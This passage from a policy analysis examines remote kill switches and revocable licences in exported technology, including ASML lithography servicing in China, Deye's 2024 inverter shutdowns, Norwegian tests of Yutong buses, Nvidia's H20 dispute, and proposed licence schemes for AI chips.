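However, the machines are a large source of spare parts. About 270 of the 343 immersion machines are the same model, so many of their components should be interchangeable. If their owners stripped one in ten, they would have 27 machines' worth of spares for the other 243. Russian airlines have kept most of their Western jets flying partly by stripping others for parts. Chip factories can tolerate less wear in their parts, though, because an error of a few nanometres can make a chip fail.

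ifeng names two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, among those able to repair DUV machines, and says that Nikon is courting Chinese customers. But the bill would impose the same restrictions on Japan as on the Netherlands, so Nikon could take over from ASML only if Tokyo resisted and Washington did not enforce its rules. Fouquet's prediction that others would take over at once is therefore reasonable for routine work but too optimistic for the most difficult repairs.

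On this evidence, a complete cut-off would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips within a year or two, though most of the machines would keep running. Whether that would be worth the permanent loss of influence depends on how long the United States needs the advantage. Fouquet's warning about the long run matters less if the next two or three years of AI development are the most important. It matters much more over a decade, because China is also building its own lithography machines. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry figure quoted by Zhang, expects these to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

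In 2026 China adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to follow another country's sanctions. If the United States refused ASML a servicing licence, China could penalise the company for stopping work, and the United States could penalise it for continuing.

### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government has blocked ASML's EUV sales to China for years, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some of the more advanced DUV machines, but it objects to Washington setting the terms. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners".

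The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the United States was not the boss in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. He also called it a double standard for the United States to ask its allies to restrict chipmaking machines while still selling China very powerful AI chips. His objection is relevant to whether cutting off service would work, though it does not rebut the case for doing so. If the Netherlands and Japan resented a ban, it might be full of exemptions, and their companies would have little reason to report each other's breaches.

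Washington can put pressure on ASML without Dutch consent. The bill would let it restrict the use of American components in foreign machines, and ASML makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego. If ASML defied an American order, it could lose access to such components and would struggle to keep building machines for its customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

This may explain why the Dutch government has concentrated on stopping the bill in Congress. It has worked with the European Commission, Germany and France to keep the measure out of the defence bill. If that fails, Sjoerdsma intends to ask the American government not to enforce the measure. He also intends to look for Dutch and European countermeasures, but has not named any. He was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

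## Chinese solar inverters switched off in a sales dispute

In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in homes in the United States and several other countries. The apparent cause was a dispute over who could sell the inverters in America, and no government seems to have ordered the shutdown. The evidence is more direct than for ASML's shut-off, which only anonymous sources describe, because Deye's customers saw their own inverters stop.

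A solar panel produces direct current, which flows one way, but homes and power grids use alternating current, which cycles back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. An inverter converts the panel's direct current to alternating current and, if the house is on the grid, synchronises its output with the grid. A hybrid inverter, the type at the centre of the Deye dispute, also charges and discharges a battery. A house with no mains supply may depend on it for all its electricity.

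Most modern inverters connect to the internet so that owners can check their output on a phone and the maker can diagnose faults, change settings and update the software. Christoph Podewils, who heads a trade group for European solar manufacturers, said in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch", normally for safety or to stabilise the grid. Unlike a Starlink terminal, an inverter can work offline, because it does not need the maker's servers to convert power.

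### The message on the screen

The shutdowns began on 15 November, according to *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German IT blog BornCity. A message on the inverter's screen told owners they could not use the device in the United States, Britain or Pakistan, and gave a contact for each country.

The message shows that Deye had restrictions for those three countries, but not that inverters stopped in all of them. BornCity collected owners' reports from the United States, Puerto Rico, Canada, Panama and Costa Rica. Deye told the German technology site heise online that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all of them in the United States (*Photovoltaics*). The reports from other countries contradict Deye's claim about location, and nobody has published an independent count of the affected inverters.

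One of the owners, a German with a house in Costa Rica, commented on BornCity's post that Deye took 16 days to supply an unlocking code. In the meantime, the house had no power, running water or working toilet. The owner then found different firmware on the inverter and needed Deye's help again to install the latest version.

### Deye, Sol-Ark and the grey market

Deye makes hybrid inverters for Sol-Ark, an American company that sells them under its own name. BornCity, relying on an account of court documents, reports that Sol-Ark has had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States since 2018. Other companies imported Deye-branded versions anyway, and Sol-Ark went to court to defend its rights.

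Some buyers knew they were taking a risk. In a forum thread that includes JakeinCanada, one person asked whether Americans could use a Deye model "without bricking the unit remotely", meaning without Deye disabling it. But solarken, an Ohio installer, had heard that many owners did not know where their inverter came from until it stopped working, according to *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*. Another installer on the forum corrected the word "counterfeit", because the inverters were genuine Deye products that importers had sold outside the official channel.

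Sol-Ark told heise that it had no control over Deye's actions and that the affected inverters were not its own, although the message on their screens suggested that Sol-Ark could help. It offered their owners equivalent inverters at a discount from 15 November to the end of the year. The shutdowns also began on 15 November, which looks suspicious, but Sol-Ark may have backdated the offer to cover everyone affected. There is no public evidence that it asked Deye to disable anything.

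Deye gave safety as the reason. It said its contracts forbid distributors to sell inverters in the United States that are not certified to UL standards, the American safety standards for electrical equipment, and that using such inverters could be dangerous. Some models may be dangerous, but that does not explain why an owner in Costa Rica lost power. The messages on the inverters also referred to exclusivity agreements, according to EG4 Electronics (2024), a rival American brand, so the sales dispute probably played a large part.

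### A command or a rule in the device?

Deye denied that it had "remotely controlled or affected the devices in any way". It said that each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised, and that the message appears automatically if the check fails.

The wording of the message partly supports this. It covered several countries at once, which suggests a stored list of restricted regions rather than orders to individual machines. But the inverters had worked normally until mid-November, when a number of them stopped at about the same time. BornCity understood from Sol-Ark's statement that inverters without an internet connection kept working. That would also rule out an expiring licence, which would have stopped offline inverters too.

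Deye most likely sent or activated a regional rule over the internet, which each inverter then applied to itself. This would be a geofence like the one SpaceX applies to Starlink around Russia, except that the block would be in the device rather than the network. One BornCity reader guessed that Deye had selected inverters by serial number from its sales records. That would also explain the mistakes, because sales records show where Deye sent an inverter, which may not be where it was installed.

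Deye could therefore be right that no employee switched off the inverter at a particular house, but that matters little to the owner, since Deye wrote the rule and issued the unlocking code. Deye's warranty terms still exclude hybrid inverters installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico and Mexico (Deye, 2025).

### Radios missing from the paperwork

Six months after the shutdowns, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral in May 2025 raised the possibility that Chinese inverters could be accessed remotely through hidden devices. It cited two unnamed people who said American experts had taken some inverters apart and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. One of the two people said batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices, including cellular radios.

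Power companies normally use a firewall, which filters network traffic, to stop an inverter from communicating directly with China. A cellular radio could bypass the firewall by connecting through a phone mast.

The two sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not establish how many inverters the experts had examined. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discovery. The US energy department told Reuters that manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and that undocumented functions "may not have malicious intent". The security expert Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (Schneier on Security, 2025).

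His criticism is fair, because a maker might use the same circuit board in several products and leave in a radio that one of them does not need. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a back door, which would require naming a model, connecting through the radio and showing that a command sent that way changes the inverter's output.

Electrek's *Trump weaponizes FCC to ban new foreign-made connected solar inverters* says that Reuters also reported a case of hardware being switched off from China. That was almost certainly the Deye shutdown, so it is not further evidence about the radios.

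### How many inverters would threaten a grid?

A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If a large amount of generation disappears at once, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and more equipment may disconnect to protect itself. The continental European grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

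This helps to explain why experts told Reuters that control of just 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption in Europe. Podewils puts the figure at about 10 GW. Using home inverters of 8 kilowatts (kW) each, an attacker who wanted to remove 3 GW would need:

3,000,000 kW ÷ 8 kW = 375,000 inverters

All of them would have to be running at full output and stop within seconds. On a cloudy day, with each running at a quarter of its capacity, it would take 1.5 million, and at night switching them off would have no effect. Chinese makers have supplied more than 200 GW of Europe's inverters, so a very large maker, or several acting together, could still switch off enough of them. But disabling 1,000 grey-market inverters would remove at most 8 megawatts, which a grid operator would hardly notice.

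DW found no case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. Some of the warnings also come from Podewils, who represents competitors that would gain from a ban. Still, he is probably right that the makers have the access. Deye showed that it could stop inverters on another continent, though not on a scale that threatened a grid.

### Lithuania limits remote access

Lithuania's parliament voted 79 to one on 12 November 2024, three days before the Deye shutdown, to keep Chinese companies out of the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kW, according to LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access* (2024). The country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size.

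The law lets plants keep the equipment. It requires them to block remote access that would let companies from countries that threaten Lithuania's security change a plant's output or turn it on or off, according to ESMC, the trade group Podewils heads. New plants had to comply from May 2025 and existing ones by May 2026. Makers can still sell inverters in Lithuania, and pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* says the law targets remote access by a maker "without involving a third party". So a Chinese maker can presumably still supply an update if someone else controls the connection and installs it.

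This is cheaper than replacing every inverter, but the law's 100 kW threshold leaves out ordinary houses. Twenty thousand homes with 8 kW inverters together have as much capacity as a 160-megawatt power station. Lithuania's energy minister, Žygimantas Vaičiūnas, said in May 2026 that Europe needed "additional measures" for Chinese parts already on its grid.

### Buses inside a mountain

In 2025 the Norwegian public transport company Ruter tested whether a foreign maker could access its vehicles remotely. It took a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere.

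Ruter announced in October that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. Yutong could also access the battery and power control system this way, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. Yutong could not steer the bus, and the cameras had no internet connection. VDL could not send software updates to its bus this way.

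The test showed a way to stop the bus remotely, but nobody used it to do so. The Danish operator Movia, whose 469 Chinese electric buses included 262 made by Yutong, began looking into the same risk. Denmark's civil protection agency said it knew of no case in which anyone had deactivated an electric bus.

Ruter found that it could isolate the buses fairly easily because they had few outside connections. It planned stricter requirements for future purchases, firewalls to keep control local, and a delay on incoming signals so that staff could examine an update before it reached a bus. Removing the SIM card would also cut the connection, but then someone would have to update every bus by hand.

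### Purchase bans in Europe and America

In May 2026 the European Commission confirmed that projects using inverters from countries it considers high-risk, including China, could no longer receive EU money. Euronews (2026) reports that the rule also covers indirect funding, such as loans from the European Investment Bank, and that the Commission relied on existing powers instead of a new law. The rule applies to grid-connected projects from November 2026 and to off-grid projects from April 2027, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026).

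The rule does not stop a household or company from buying a Chinese inverter with its own money. Abnett, Twidale and Chestney calculated in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* that the rule would affect at least 14 GW of new solar capacity a year, more than a fifth of what the EU installs. European inverters cost 20% to 40% more than Chinese ones, but the inverter is a small part of a solar installation, so the whole system costs only about 2% more. Jan Krcmar of the Czech Solar Association, whose members include the Chinese inverter maker Huawei, expected installations to fall by at least two thirds over the next few years. That seems far too high if price is the only problem, but he also stressed that customers need technical support from the maker. China's commerce ministry said it "refuses to accept" the restriction.

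The United States imposed a broader ban. On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made inverters to a list of equipment it will not authorise. Security agencies quoted in the notice warned that remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters" (FCC, 2026). Stores can still sell models that were already authorised, and owners can keep using them.

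Electrek pointed out that a maker might be able to avoid the ban by selling an inverter without a radio and letting the installer plug one in later. A second notice, FCC (2026), closed this loophole on 20 August by including any inverter designed to accept a communication device, wired or wireless. It also exempted inverters that cannot connect to the public grid, on the grounds that their failure would cause only local harm. The American ban therefore protects the grid rather than the owner, and does not stop a maker from switching off the inverter in a remote cabin with no mains supply.

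A week later President Trump banned imports of inverters, transformers and other power equipment that could endanger the grid, Norman (2026) reports in *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks*. The Chinese embassy had already objected to the planned inverter ban, telling Reuters that it opposed "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to China's state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*).

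A foreign maker can apply for an exemption from the FCC's ban. But Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found that the application covers ownership, suppliers and plans to manufacture in the United States, and includes no audit of the software. An American-made inverter could allow just as much remote access as a Chinese one. An American company would control that access, so a buyer in another country would still be exposed to a shutdown from abroad.

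### Updates and locks use the same connection

Disconnecting an inverter from its maker stops the maker from shutting it down remotely, but also from sending security updates. An owner usually cannot tell whether a software update fixes a flaw, adds a lock or does both.

Hackers can also target the connection. *60 Hurts per Second*, by the security company Bitdefender, describes flaws in the online platforms that Deye and another company, Solarman, use to manage solar plants. The plants had a combined capacity of 195 GW, about a fifth of the world's solar output. A hacker who broke into such a platform might be able to interfere with customers' equipment without the maker's cooperation.

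A household can avoid much of this risk by disconnecting its inverter from the internet and controlling it over a local network. The inverter will miss updates, but an attacker on the internet will have no direct way in. A large solar farm has less choice because its operator, and often the grid operator, must be able to adjust its output remotely. The farm needs that connection even if it blocks the manufacturer's access, so it still needs security updates.

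The FCC's rules would have stopped makers from updating inverters already in American homes. On the day it announced its ban, the agency waived those rules until at least January 2029 for software that protects consumers. Stoel Rives notes that the FCC had made similar exceptions for drones and routers, because blocking repairs would defeat the purpose of a security ban. The waiver lets foreign makers keep the access to installed inverters that the FCC considers a threat.

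Having someone else check and install the updates, as Lithuania's law appears to allow and Ruter planned to do, is a reasonable compromise. It reduces the risk of a sudden mass shutdown, because installation can stop if an update disables the first few machines. It is less reliable against a lock set to activate months later, and the checks delay urgent repairs. It also requires trained staff, which a power company can afford but a household cannot.

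### A high price for a sales dispute

Deye gained very little from the shutdown, which at most gave Sol-Ark's market some protection and warned unofficial importers. Competitors took advantage within days. On 19 November EG4 and its Chinese partner Luxpowertek publicly pledged never to install code that disables customers' hardware.

The shutdown gave supporters of restrictions a real example, but Deye was not to blame for all the restrictions that followed. Lithuania had already passed its law, and the United States had restricted Huawei's telecoms equipment years earlier. BornCity's author complained that people had smiled at his earlier warnings that remote access could be used this way.

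The EU's funding rule also affects Chinese companies that had no part in the dispute with Sol-Ark, including Huawei and Sungrow, which supply far more of Europe's inverters than Deye. A government that hoped to use inverters as a weapon in a future war would have had even more reason than these companies to want Deye to settle its dispute in court, because buyers who learn about the switch may disconnect their inverters or choose another supplier, leaving fewer to disable.

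However, buyers have been slow to remove the switches. Two years later, most Chinese inverters in Europe are still in place, because replacing working equipment is expensive and no new rule requires it. Customers may also become suspicious without a shutdown, as China did with American AI chips in 2025.

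## The H20 dispute and revocable licences for AI chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within US export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator wanted Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. No owner seems to have complained that an H20 had stopped working. The US government had blocked sales of the chip in April and agreed to allow them again only about two weeks before the summons.

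### The regulator's evidence

In public, the regulator based its case on American sources. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), it cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking on exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips have "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) pointed to Senator Tom Cotton's bill, introduced in May, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on export-restricted AI chips.

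The regulator did not name the experts. It may have been referring to an earlier Reuters report on Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist. Foster said the technology to track chips after their sale was readily available and Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts agreed with him, but only about tracking. Foster also wanted a shutdown function and planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but this does not show that the H20 had such a function.

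Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It then argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that nobody should build back doors or kill switches into chips, mainly because hackers and hostile governments could find and use any switch meant for the authorities. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but gave the US government a way in. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip, and the government's access made people trust it less. Nvidia also rejected the comparison with locks on stolen phones, because a phone's owner controls those, and compared a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

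This is a good argument against secret switches, but a weaker one against a switch that the maker discloses and lets outsiders inspect. Nvidia also listed CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the products that depend on its processors, but a rule could exempt most of these. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft of one chip-location bill explicitly excluded consumer hardware.

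Nvidia's denial is probably true. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a remote shutdown of an H20, and Nvidia would have risked its whole foreign business by hiding a kill switch in the chip. But a chip without a kill switch today could acquire one later. Petrie's first design for chip licences, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), proposed using a firmware update to add the licence check to chips already sold. A suspicious owner could decline the update but would then miss its security fixes, as owners of disconnected inverters do.

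### Advice to Chinese buyers

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work. The following month, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. The authorities gave this guidance privately and did not publish a general ban.

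Security was probably only part of the reason. China wants its companies to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic makers. The Financial Times also reported that Chinese officials had taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Still, the American bills gave the regulator an easy justification. Unlike Deye, which lost its customers' trust by stopping their inverters, Nvidia lost sales at least partly over a function that no law required and that it denied having.

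Some Chinese buyers want the chips anyway. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The buyers of these computers evidently do not expect anyone to switch the machines off.

### Location checks and the defence bill

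House members introduced their version of the location bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. That text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

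That text requires no shutdown function, but it could lead to one. Within a year, the department would have to study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If it found a mechanism suitable, it would have to require it within another two years. A bill enacted on those terms at the end of 2026 could therefore make an off-switch compulsory by the end of 2029 without another vote in Congress. CSIS reads the draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The House text as introduced has no such clause, though the department would have to consider whether each mechanism created new vulnerabilities.

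The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill would allow checks by inspecting facilities, by having companies attest to where their chips are, or by having each chip signal its location when it comes online.

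One way to check a chip's signal is to time it. A server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away:

10 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

A fast enough reply rules out mainland China as the chip's location, provided the reply really comes from that chip. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion also delays messages. A chip that never goes online sends no reply.

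The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups also wanted the technology validated at a global scale first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. It added that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

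Foster supports the bill, but Nvidia's own software makes his account believable. In December 2025 the company announced a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for customers with many chips. It told Wccftech that the software could indicate which country a chip was running in. Nvidia stressed that the service was optional and that its processors had no hardware tracking or kill switches. Converge Digest (2026) reported that by May 2026 the service was free for three generations of data-centre chips, including Hopper, the H20's generation.

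Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Fleet Intelligence helps detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company can stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The program is optional, so it will not catch a smuggler who declines to install it. It might reveal that chips have disappeared from the data centre of a customer who did install it, unless that customer is selling them.

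Senators packaged two AI chip bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, with the MATCH Act for the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. None of the three was law by early December 2026. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group, estimates a chance as high as 65% that at least a couple of the measures will pass.

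### The export rules in force

The newest US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to foreign data centres that would supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. It also requires one for most exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Washington still considers sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, case by case.

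The licences are legal permissions to ship a chip or supply its computing power, and the chip does not check them. The rule's main measures do not include a shutdown function, and no other US rule in force appears to require one.

Under the November rule, the owner of a data centre in Malaysia needs a new licence if the centre starts renting its chips to a Chinese company after the export. An owner who ignores this risks penalties, including losing access to future chips, but the chips already installed keep running, which is why officials might want revocable licences. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect.

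### How an expiring chip licence works

Two American research organisations proposed revocable licences for AI chips in early 2024. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security described "operating licences" that a chip's holder would have to renew. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a similar system, which they called offline licensing. Kulp's team hoped it would let companies export chips that export rules would otherwise restrict, because the United States could still stop the chips from working later.

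Petrie's design followed that April. His sample licence allowed one particular chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 2 gigahertz would use up in about six days. He thought a firmware version could be ready within 12 months in the best case, and a stronger version built into the hardware in two to four years. The target date for the firmware version passed in spring 2025, and no chipmaker seems to have adopted either version.

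Petrie described the hardware version in more detail in 2025. The chip first generates a long random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. This might be a national regulator or a treaty body. If the authority approves, it sends back a signed licence that is valid only for that number. The chip then checks the signature and the number, and adds a fixed amount of computing to its allowance only if both are correct.

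The allowance falls with each operation. Before it reaches zero, the owner has to renew the licence by sending the authority a new random number. Each licence matches only one number, so an old licence cannot be reused. The authority can refuse renewal by not responding, and the chip then stops when its allowance runs out.

The authority signs each licence with a private key that it keeps secret. Every chip carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one, so a holder who opens the chip and reads the public key still cannot forge a licence. But anyone who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences, so the authority would have to guard it extremely well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names forged licences as a major risk for the same reason.

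To make the check harder to remove, Petrie would repeat it in thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. Each would have about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Revoking a licence need not disable a chip completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that an unlicensed chip could keep running at reduced capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses always allowing a basic set of safe operations. With either approach, a hospital could keep using its chips during a licensing dispute, but anyone who seized the chips could also keep using them.

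The number of governments that can sign a licence also matters. If a licence from any one of several governments is enough, a refusal by the United States alone would not stop a buyer's chips, but a single government friendly to whoever seized the chips could keep them running. If several governments have to agree, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. A government that dislikes depending on the United States would want one signature to be enough, while the United States would probably want to require several.

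The authority also has to know which renewals to refuse. Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips, secretly sells 1,000 of them to China and keeps requesting licences for all 10,000. The licences are small files that anyone can forward, so the smuggled chips would keep working. The authority would need location checks or inspections to discover the sale before it could refuse the right renewals. The Chip Security Act requires only location tracking, but that tracking could therefore become the first part of a licensing system.

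### From 90 days to seven

Suppose a state seizes 10,000 chips with 90-day licences, and their renewal dates are spread evenly over the next 90 days. The authority learns of the seizure at once and refuses all further renewals. Some chips stop that day and others have nearly 90 days left, so on average they run for another 45 days. About 6,667 are still running after 30 days, about 3,333 after 60 days, and none after 90 days.

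Together, the seized chips could do 450,000 chip-days of work before the last one stopped. That is almost four times what DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using to train its V3 model in 2024 (2.8 million chip-hours, or about 116,000 chip-days).

A shorter licence reduces this but makes lawful users more vulnerable. The last column of the table shows how many of 10,000 lawful chips would stop if each chip renewed its licence on the day it ran out and the licensing service failed for three days.

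| Licence term | Average time seized chips run | Longest time | Work by 10,000 seized chips | Lawful chips stopped by a three-day failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 450,000 chip-days | 333 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 150,000 chip-days | 1,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 35,000 chip-days | 4,286 |

With seven-day licences, the seized chips do less than a third of the work DeepSeek needed, but a three-day failure stops 43% of everyone else's chips. The damage could be greater, because a large training run uses thousands of chips together and may halt if a few stop.

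Lawful users could protect themselves by renewing early, but this would also let an army that seized the chips use them for longer. If users renewed a 30-day licence every week, each chip would always have at least 23 days left, and a three-day failure would stop none of them. Seized chips would then have between 23 and 30 days left, or 26.5 on average instead of 15.

The example assumes that the authority notices smuggling immediately. If the authority takes 30 days to notice, it keeps renewing the chips' licences in the meantime. With 90-day licences, the chips then run for an average of 75 days after being smuggled, and 120 at most.

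Petrie's design would change these figures in two ways. It counts operations instead of days, so a holder could run the chips at half speed for twice as long, though they would do no more work in total. The allowance also resets to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a smuggler who unplugged the chips to move them would need new licences before using them. An army that captured a working data centre could avoid the reset by keeping the power on. A power cut at a lawful data centre would also stop every chip until new licences arrived, and faults in the licensing circuits could stop chips too.

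Secure sites that never connect to the internet could receive licences on a physical drive, but Petrie's chips would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data with each request. Although that is only a few pages of text, the owner of a secret data centre might worry about what else the data contained.

### AI chips compared with the earlier equipment

Unlike a Starlink terminal, which is useless without SpaceX's satellites, an AI chip needs only electricity, cooling and a connection to the other chips in the building. A state can therefore cut its data centre off from the outside world and still train models. But if a customer rents chips in someone else's data centre, the operator can end that customer's access at once.

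A state can also hold far more identical chips than aircraft or harvesters. Iran received 79 F-14s, and the soldiers in Melitopol took 27 machines of several kinds. A state with 10,000 identical chips could ruin 100 of them in a laboratory and lose only 1% of its computing power. It could also keep some as spares.

A data centre full of AI chips would need fewer spares than an airline does. The chips have no moving parts and no lenses that need a specialist to realign them. They do fail, but technicians can replace a faulty one without the maker's help. If Nvidia ended its support, the holder would miss new software and security fixes, but the existing software would keep working. Withdrawing support might reduce the output of ASML's machines in China within a year or two, but it would affect a data centre much less.

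These three differences make AI chips hard to stop by the methods used on the earlier equipment, which is the main reason for building a licence into them. Control would then depend almost entirely on the licence. If a laboratory found a design flaw that defeated the licence on one chip, the holder could probably copy the workaround to all 10,000, whereas Russian technicians who bypass the tracker on one lathe may still have to visit the next factory to repeat the work.

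### What a laboratory could do

The main doubt about chip licences is whether they could withstand a physical attack by a well-funded laboratory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that mechanisms that resist adversaries may be hard to design. Petrie mainly targets a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, not a state. Ansari reports that there was still no working prototype in April 2026, so laboratories had no finished chip of this kind to attack.

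Today's AI chips would not have revocable licences. Petrie notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips then take even longer to replace the old ones. A firmware version could arrive sooner, but a state could defeat it more easily. China would also be unlikely to knowingly buy chips with revocable licences, since it discouraged purchases of the H20 over a function it only suspected the chip had. The licences would mainly affect chips smuggled or seized after other countries had bought them.

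The best reply to the doubt about laboratories is that the lock may not have to hold forever, because AI chips lose their relative value quickly. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued, and a state seized 4% of the total and took 20 months to defeat the licences, the total would have quadrupled by then and the seized chips would make up only 1% of it. A captured harvester loses much less of its value while someone works on the lock.

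Cost might help as well. If the engineers had to treat each chip separately, and a team needed a week for each, 20 teams could unlock about 1,040 chips in a year:

20 × 52 = 1,040

That is about a tenth of the 10,000 chips in the example. The state might spend the money on its own chip industry instead, which would also be less likely to leave it with many broken chips.

This reply is fairly persuasive for a single seizure during a crisis, when a year's delay could matter a lot. It is weaker if the same design stays in use for several generations, because a laboratory that took 20 months to defeat the first batch might unlock the next in weeks. It also fails if the engineers find a flaw that works on every chip, since most of the 20 teams would then be unnecessary. The Chip Security Act as introduced would have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of defeating such mechanisms at scale,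 and there seems to be no public estimate for a licensed AI chip.
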